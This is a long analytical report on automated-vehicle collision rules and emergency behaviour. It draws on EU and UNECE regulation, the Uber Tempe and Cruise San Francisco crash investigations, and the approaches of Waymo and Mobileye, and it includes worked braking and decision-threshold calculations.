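The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 24 March 2026, but it did not change the clause on unavoidable risk, the formula or the conditions for mitigation. It also introduced a stricter rule for automated valet parking. A car parking itself must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, so its manufacturer can't rely on mitigation instead.

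The maximum speed for valet parking is 30 km/h, which is far too fast for a car to stop in time between rows of parked vehicles. By the formula's braking figures, it would need 7.9 metres to stop. If a child might step out one metre ahead, the car could drive no faster than about 8 km/h. Drivers looking for a parking space might find that slow, but nobody is in the car's way for long, and the manufacturer doesn't have to decide whom the car should hit.

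The manufacturer decides how small a person the system has to detect. It must specify a "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the authority then tests the car with such an object. A toddler sitting on the ground could be smaller. The duty to avoid all collisions would still cover the toddler, but the car could pass those tests without having to detect a child that small.

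### Other countries' rules

In June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle standards many countries outside Europe also use, adopted rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules have two versions. UN Regulation 185 provides for official approval of vehicles (UNECE, 2026). The other version is a technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026).

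UNECE's regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained this approach in a session report that accompanies the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). An inspector can check on a test track whether a shuttle stops with 1.41 seconds' warning, but to assess a safety case, the inspector has to judge whether the manufacturer considered the right dangers and has good enough evidence. This allows for situations that no formula covers, though two manufacturers could present convincing cases for vehicles that choose differently between a pedestrian and a cyclist.

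Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Britain, China and the United States among the markets that endorsed the regulation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the country's roads safer overall. This general standard is useful before an emergency, because a careful and competent driver would slow down beside parked vans. It is less useful in Kohler's situation, where two careful drivers might steer in different directions and neither would be to blame.

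China's delegate told the UN forum that her country's regulation builds on the draft UN rules and adds more detailed provisions. In the United States, the road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), invited public comments on the draft to help the government decide its position. US states have done most of the country's regulating. Arizona's 2021 law requires a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails, but has no rule for choosing between people the car might hit.

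## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The state had very few rules for automated vehicles at the time. As long as a human operator sat inside, the car only had to follow the rules for ordinary traffic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

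Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, with one operator in the driver's seat and no passengers.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted movement |
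|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
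| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It had slowed by then, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not identify that she was crossing the road. It assigned each type of object a typical goal, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. Each change therefore made the software treat her as a new object with no recorded movement. Two positions a second apart should have been enough to show that she was walking towards the car's lane.

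The software never consistently classified her as a pedestrian. If it had, it could have predicted her path from her speed. It did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for anyone away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing there.

### Two rules for emergencies

Two rules applied in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that increased by more than 5 m/s² per second.

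Uber's automated driving system (ADS) used "action suppression", which the NTSB describes as "a 1-second period during which the ADS would suppress braking". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber said the delay was meant to prevent false alarms.

The second rule applied if the danger remained after the delay. If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm for the operator and slowed down gradually. It was "not designed to apply maximum braking only to lessen the severity of a collision".

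Other accounts differ on the alarm. Fortune (2018), quoting the NTSB's preliminary report, wrote that the system was not designed to alert the operator, while IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the alarm and the delay began together. According to the NTSB's final report, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and the alarm sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

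Either rule alone would have prevented any useful braking. If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would still have slowed gradually, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. Removing only the second rule would have given the brakes 0.2 seconds to work, enough to slow the car by about 1 km/h.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and already slowing at about 1 m/s². Without the two rules, it could have started to brake at once, but Uber's limits let the braking build up only slowly, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 50 km/h. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

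The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

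Uber's second rule also made the outcome depend on tiny differences in distance. Suppose that a car is travelling at 70 km/h and its brakes take full effect at once. If a pedestrian is 27 metres ahead, a deceleration of 7 m/s² is just enough to stop in time, so the car brakes fully. If she is 40 centimetres closer, the car would hit her at about 8 km/h under full braking. But the car slows gradually because it can no longer avoid her, and at 2 m/s² it would hit her at about 59 km/h.

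The system had been detecting something for 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency, and the delay then gave it another second to check. The rule could be justified for objects that suddenly appear right in front of a car, since these may be more likely to be sensor errors than people, but Herzberg had not suddenly appeared. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that refusing to brake when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous.

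### How dangerous unnecessary braking is

Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. It is unclear how many of those drivers hit the car because it braked needlessly.

An investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, provides better evidence. NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise's cars and found ten crashes and four injuries. *Cruise Driverless Car Recall Closes Sudden Braking Investigation* quotes the agency as saying that four of the crashes involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. A car that brakes to protect one such person can therefore endanger another.

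According to the recall notice quoted in GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024), Cruise's software could wrongly predict the movements of someone following closely or respond incorrectly to a risk ahead. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* (2024) reported that Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024 and corrected the fault with a software update.

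Tesla's "phantom braking" has been much less harmful. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into 695,000 cars, citing a "low demonstrated hazard" (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The agency's summary lists about 25,900 reports and no crashes. In a typical case, a car travelling at motorway speed lost 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds (The Brake Report, 2026). After software updates, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026 (*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, 2026).

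The Tesla figures suggest that a car can slow moderately for a false alarm without much danger to the people behind it. They don't show that emergency stops are harmless, because most of these cars slowed less sharply than in an emergency stop, and a driver was there to press the accelerator.

### When a car should brake

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *F* the harm to expect from a hard stop, and *L* the extra harm to the person ahead if the car waits before braking. Braking at once costs *F* whether or not anyone is there. Waiting costs *L* only if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is *pL*. Braking at once is therefore better if

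*p* > *F*/*L*

Cruise's figures give about 0.0005 injuries per hard stop (4 divided by 7,632). Suppose that braking a second earlier reduces a pedestrian's chance of serious injury by 0.4 (an invented figure). Braking then prevents more injuries than it causes, on average, if the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds 0.0005/0.4 = 0.00125, or one in 800, so the car should brake even when it calculates a 99.8% probability that nobody is there.

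| Harm from a hard stop (*F*) | Harm avoided by braking early (*L*) | Brake if the hazard is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.125% |
| 0.005 | 0.4 | 1.25% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 5% |

The third row shows that even if a hard stop were a hundred times as dangerous as Cruise's figures suggest, the car should still brake for what is probably a false alarm. In the last row, braking early helps the pedestrian very little, perhaps because the car has almost reached her.

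These figures are rough. Some of Cruise's hard stops may have been justified, and a collision from behind could be worse on a faster road. But the calculation counts every injury equally, although a pedestrian hit at 63 km/h will usually be hurt far more badly than a driver in a rear-end crash. Giving the pedestrian's injuries more weight would lower the threshold further.

*F* also depends on who is behind the car. On an empty road, it is close to zero apart from the risk to the occupants. Uber's car had rear-facing radars and cameras, so it could have braked at once when nobody was following. It could also have braked moderately while it checked the hazard. One second of braking at 3 m/s² reduces a car's speed by about 11 km/h, and the car can release the brakes if the alarm proves false.

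The formula gives even less support to Uber's second rule. Once the car had spent a second confirming the danger, *p* was presumably high, so the possibility of a false alarm was no longer a good reason to avoid braking.

Designers have to consider comfort as well as safety, because few passengers would put up with hundreds of needless emergency stops for every real one. Streetsblog California (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often and gives a less comfortable ride. Lee also reported that Uber was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. A designer can add discomfort to *F*, but then has to decide how many uncomfortable stops to accept to save one pedestrian's life.

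The two risks also fell on different people. Needless braking endangered the operator and the people behind the car, most of whom were inside vehicles, and it would have made Uber's technology look unready. Late braking endangered people in front of the car, such as Herzberg, who gained nothing from a smoother ride.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It did not treat the software as the main cause. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly.

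The Board also blamed what it called automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had put two people in each car but removed the second in autumn 2017, partly to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

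The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, together with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgment.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the Board named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor, even though it recognised that she would inevitably lose vigilance. His criticism of the Board is persuasive when applied to the emergency rules. Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency, but its software gave no warning during the one second in which a warning might have helped her. Murphy and Woods would be unlikely to call this a smooth handover of control. Still, boredom doesn't fully excuse the operator for watching television at the wheel, which Uber's rules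 prohibited.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 40 km/h. It put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department.

Uber's new software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on after Uber changed the frequency of its own radars.

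Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. If so, the delay may have been unnecessary, at least at low speed. But Uber was then testing on a single short loop and had improved other parts of the software at the same time, so this is weak evidence about a car travelling at 72 km/h on a busy road.

Uber also ran the new software on the sensor data from Tempe. It recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Braking at about 2.5 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time without an emergency stop, and a driver following at a normal distance would have had little trouble stopping behind it.

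## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

Five years after Uber's car braked too late, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco braked, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise, a General Motors company, later recalled its robotaxis over needless hard braking. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with the authorities and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

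At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars started across the intersection, and a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

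| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it is doing 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h; the robotaxi is doing 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
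| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. A computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had called for braking as she landed. It did so half a second later, after its software had lost track of her during her collision with the Nissan.

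The robotaxi had a better chance of avoiding the woman earlier. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but it only checked whether such paths conflicted with the robotaxi's own. If the robotaxi had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have stopped more than 15 metres short of where she ended up. Exponent nevertheless writes that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) adds that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

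### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the notice it filed with NHTSA, the choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car, and how severe it seemed.

As a precaution, the software treated anything the car hit as a vulnerable road user unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large object, so its failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what it did next.

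The software misidentified which side of the car had hit the woman. It inferred the point of contact from where it had last tracked her. She was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It therefore selected an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop that would have kept the car in place after a frontal impact.

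The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no lane further out to pull into. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even though it had misjudged the impact.

The car could have gone on for up to 30 metres, but it stopped sooner because the woman's body resisted its movement and one wheel began to spin. The software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car and gradually stopped it, with the left rear tyre on her legs. The software never identified a person after the impact, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

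### A blocked lane or a person underneath

Moving a car out of traffic after a minor collision can prevent a second crash and keep the road clear for ambulances. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over so quickly because of this criticism. The published reports give no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition, which despite its name may not be the safest state for people nearby. According to the recall notice, the manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption".

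Moving off is dangerous if someone is under the car or right beside it. Cruise's software could not measure this danger directly. It could check its map to see whether the car was blocking a lane, but it judged the danger underneath by where the impact had been, which assumes that only a frontal collision can leave a person in the way of the wheels. Even a correctly identified side impact is weak evidence that the wheels are clear, because someone who falls beside a car can end up in front of a rear wheel.

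The car had other evidence of what had happened. It had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds, its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her, and its anti-lock brakes had reacted when the front wheel ran over her. A rule against moving while a pedestrian was unaccounted for would have kept the car still.

The two harms can be compared in the same way as early braking and false alarms. Let *q* be the probability that someone is under or beside the car, *D* the harm to expect from moving if so, and *B* the harm to expect from standing still until somebody has checked. Moving at once is better only if

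*q* < *B*/*D*

Suppose that checking takes a minute and that moving a car with a person underneath causes an average of 0.5 additional serious injuries. These figures and the values of *B* below are invented.

| Where the car is | Harm from waiting a minute (*B*) | Move at once only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| City street at night | 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| Motorway lane | 0.02 | 4% |
| Next to a fire, with passengers who can't get out | 0.3 | 60% |

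Cruise's car had just hit something that it was treating as a person and could no longer locate, so *q* must have been far above 0.02%, and probably above 4%. Even if waiting on that street were a hundred times as dangerous as the table assumes, the limit would be only 2%. The car also needed to wait only a few seconds for help. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

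### The recall and the missing facts

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. The notice says that with the update the robotaxi "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". It describes the defect as pulling over when that is "not the desired post-collision response", but doesn't explain when pulling over is desired or what Cruise changed. An engineer at another company could not build the corrected rule from the notice, and a regulator could not use it to predict what the car would do after a different kind of collision.

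On the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. They planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in several meetings a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing everything, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a version of the video without the dragging, and its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and the injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, though the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors.

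### What a better rule would have to say

The simplest rule would be to stop and stay put after any impact that might have involved a person. It would have prevented the dragging, and it is probably right on an ordinary street. It is less suitable on a motorway, where a car that hit a plastic bag and couldn't rule out that it was a person would stop in the fast lane among vehicles travelling at 120 km/h. In a tunnel fire, the rule would keep the passengers in the smoke, and the stopped car might block the way out for everyone behind it. Opening the doors is better than driving on if the passengers can get out and walk. Otherwise the rule needs an exception for fire, and somebody has to decide how strong the evidence of a fire must be before the car drives on.

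A designer could instead let the car move once it has accounted for everyone. Koopman proposes, as a minimum, that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before it moves. Under this rule, Cruise's car would have stayed put until it found the woman it had been tracking. But a car can't account for a person its sensors never detected, such as a child who ran out from behind a van and went straight under the bumper, so it would also need to treat an unexplained bump as a possible person. If a serious crash broke its sensors or covered them in dirt, the car might never have enough evidence to move, even if another vehicle was approaching from behind.

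Koopman would also have the car wait for a remote human before moving after an injury. A person can interpret a picture of two legs beside a wheel far more easily than software that has not encountered one before. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote worker saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not interview the worker to confirm this. Cruise's remote staff described the crash as a minor collision, and there is no sign that any of them called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. A rule that relies on remote staff must therefore also specify what they should check and whom they should call.

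They also depend on the car's cameras and a working connection. In a tunnel there may be no signal, so the car needs a default, which should depend on how long it has been waiting. With the figures above, waiting ten minutes in a motorway lane would cause 0.2 serious injuries on average if the danger stayed the same from minute to minute. That would raise the limit for moving from 4% to 40%. A car that had only lost a wing mirror could then reasonably move slowly onto the hard shoulder, but one that had probably run someone over should still stay where it was.

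If a car catches fire with a woman trapped under it, driving off may drag her and staying may burn her. If there are also passengers who can't get out, this is a harm dilemma in the full sense. It arises after the collision, so a specification that deals only with the seconds before an impact doesn't cover it.

### What operators do now

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had a similar problem in San Francisco in May 2025. An electric scooter hit one of its stationary robotaxis, and the rider fell to the ground right next to the car. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the empty car then started to move but did not touch the rider. Carscoops reports that this happened because a car that was stopped or moving very slowly might fail to detect people lying in certain places immediately beside it. This really was a collision at the side of the car, so better detection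 of where the impact occurred would not have helped.

Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles to track people nearby more closely and to prevent movement when someone is near, according to Carrier Management (2025). Preventing movement deals with the danger more directly than Cruise's choice between frontal and side impacts did. But it also lets anyone hold a car in place by standing next to it, including someone who wants to rob the passenger.

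Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and a specially trained team in the United States that responds to collisions (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). That staffing may be enough on a normal evening, but hundreds of cars could need help at once after an earthquake.

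A stopped car can cause trouble even without a collision. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video from the scene of a shooting in Austin, in which a woman pleads with a Waymo car to go. A police officer scanned a code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff, got in and drove it to a parking garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes.

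American regulators have so far dealt with movement after a crash mainly through recalls after something has gone wrong. A law like Arizona's, which requires a minimal risk condition, doesn't settle whether a car may move after a crash, because Cruise's car was trying to reach that condition when it dragged the woman. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published an investigation of remote assistance that found a "patchwork of safety practices", with companies differing widely in response times and staff qualifications. The senator asked NHTSA to look into these practices.

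The companies also differ in what remote staff may do. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, told Senator Markey's office that its specialists can only give advice, which the lorry's software follows if it can do so safely. Waymo's remote assistants don't drive its cars either, but some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at about 3 km/h. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that they have done this only in training. At that speed, a car travels 0.9 metres in the second or so someone watching needs to react, compared with 3.4 metres at the speed Cruise's car reached. Moving 0.9 metres could still injure a person under the wheels, so the staff would have to look there first.

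## How Waymo and Mobileye design cars to avoid crashes

Waymo and Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driving technology to carmakers, have both published accounts of what an automated car should do when a crash is coming, and neither account ranks victims. Waymo compares its car with an attentive human driver, while Mobileye defines the distances a car must keep and blames whoever fails to respond when a gap becomes too small. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo mainly aims to avoid causing collisions, but it also works to mitigate those that other drivers cause through inattention, aggression or speeding.

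### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's test covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the company simulates each conflict and compares its software's results with those of a modelled human driver. They call this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired" and "eyes on the conflict". No real person drives like this all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away to adjust the controls or reach for something.

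NIEON's reaction time comes from data on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. They reacted faster to a sudden hazard than to one that developed gradually, so Waymo uses a straight line:

reaction time = *c* + *m* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and *c* and *m* are constants. With invented values of 0.4 seconds for *c* and 0.5 for *m*, NIEON reacts after 0.5 seconds to a child who comes into view within 0.2 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to a car that takes 2 seconds to drift over the lane marking.

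Lowering *c* makes NIEON react faster in every conflict, like picking a quicker person from the population. Waymo uses a lower *c* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so its software has to match a driver with faster reactions in those cases. Waymo therefore gives vulnerable people extra protection by making the test harder, without publishing any weights for the car's own decisions.

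NIEON has another advantage over real drivers. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome, while a real driver has to choose before knowing the result.

### Collisions avoided and collisions made milder

Waymo keeps two scores, one for collisions of any kind and one for serious injury events. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the probability of an injury of grade 3 or worse meets a set threshold. The Munich planner uses the same injury grade.

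| Who or what the car hits | Probability that counts as a serious injury event |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 5% |
| A child on foot | 1.5% |
| Any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist | 10% |

Waymo chose a lower figure for children because its injury estimates for pedestrians ignored age, and the lower part of a car is more likely to strike a child. The lower figure gives engineers who want to pass the test a reason to work harder on avoiding children, though it isn't an instruction for the car to prefer children to adults. The other two figures are harder to understand, because an 8% chance of serious injury counts as a serious event if the car hits another vehicle but not if it hits an adult on foot.

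The software must do at least as well as NIEON on both scores. In a made-up example, Waymo tests two versions of the software in 100 conflicts.

| Result | NIEON | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Collision, but not a serious injury event | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Serious injury event | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Version A passes because it has 30 collisions to NIEON's 40, and its number of serious events is no higher. Version B fails because it has 45 collisions, even though it has only a third as many serious events as NIEON. A designer might accept five extra minor collisions to prevent ten serious injuries, but Waymo's test doesn't allow this trade-off.

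Waymo requires the software to beat NIEON overall in each group of similar conflicts, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. The software also has to beat NIEON across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. It may therefore hit a pedestrian whom NIEON would have missed, as long as it makes up for this elsewhere in the group. Because Waymo counts vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists, fewer collisions with cars can't make up for extra collisions with pedestrians.

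Kusano and colleagues cite reconstructions of real fatal crashes to argue that NIEON is a demanding standard. When NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk, by avoiding some crashes and making others less severe. Even an attentive driver could not have removed the remaining 16% by reacting well.

The test also leaves out some of the harm that an emergency manoeuvre can cause. If the car swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian, Waymo doesn't estimate the risk that a driver uninvolved in the original conflict will then hit it. Kusano and colleagues explain that they would have to predict how other people would behave. But a harm dilemma often involves this choice between the person in front and somebody in the next lane.

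### Braking in the lane

Kusano and colleagues write that Waymo's car may stop or enter another lane to avoid a collision. But their test compares outcomes, and Waymo doesn't appear to have published the rule its software uses to choose between braking and swerving. So an outsider can't tell how certain it must be that the next lane is empty before the car swerves, or what the car does when somebody is in the way on every side.

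Braking in the lane is a sensible default in towns because, at low speeds, a car needs less distance to stop than to swerve around an obstacle. A car travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. To move *y* metres sideways with a sideways acceleration *s*, it needs *v*√(2*y*/*s*) metres. If *a* is 8 m/s², *s* is 6 m/s² and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to clear the obstacle, braking takes less distance at speeds below about 13 m/s (47 km/h), ignoring any delay.

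| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.3 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 18.1 m |

Below about 47 km/h, a car needs less room to avoid an obstacle by braking than by swerving. A car that brakes too late still hits the obstacle at a lower speed, while one that swerves too late hits it almost as fast as before, because its tyres have used most of their grip for steering. People in the next lane also expect the car to stay in its own.

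On a fast road, though, a car that only braked would hit people it could have steered round. The default of braking therefore needs an exception for swerving into a clear lane, and a definition of "clear".

### Mobileye's following distance

Mobileye proposed its rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They begin with one car following another. The car behind has to keep far enough back that it will not hit the one in front, whatever that car does within stated limits. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, which in simpler symbols is

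*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

- *d* is the smallest safe gap, or zero if the result is negative.
- *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the hardest it might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least deceleration it must then achieve.
- *B* is the hardest the front car might brake.

The formula adds the rear car's braking distance to the distance it covers before responding, then subtracts the front car's braking distance. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres, or about 1.6 seconds of driving.

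If the rear car has to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap shrinks to 9 metres. So whoever sets *b* chooses between harder stops for the passengers and a larger gap that other drivers will keep cutting into. The values also limit what Mobileye can prove. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the last term becomes zero, and a rear car braking at only 4 m/s² would need a gap of 34.9 metres.

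When the gap falls below *d*, RSS classes the situation as dangerous, and the rear car must make the "proper response", which here is to brake at *b* or more once the response time is over. If the cars collide, whichever one didn't respond properly is to blame. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a mathematical study of the rules, explains that two cars that meet head-on in the same lane share the responsibility. The gap must then allow for the worst that either car might do before braking.

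RSS sets safe distances to the side as well. Mobileye also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The car may therefore swerve round a pedestrian into an empty lane, but not into a lane where it would hit someone else.

### Blame and harm

Critics of such rules usually argue that avoiding blame is different from minimising harm. RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, but the car can still be in any number of accidents that others cause. Suppose that a cyclist falls in front of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, the cyclist has a 40% chance of serious injury. If it also moves half a metre to the left, it will miss him but scrape a car in the next lane, whose driver has a 1% chance of serious injury. Mobileye's rule forbids the scrape, but the Munich planner, which weighs risks explicitly, might well choose it.

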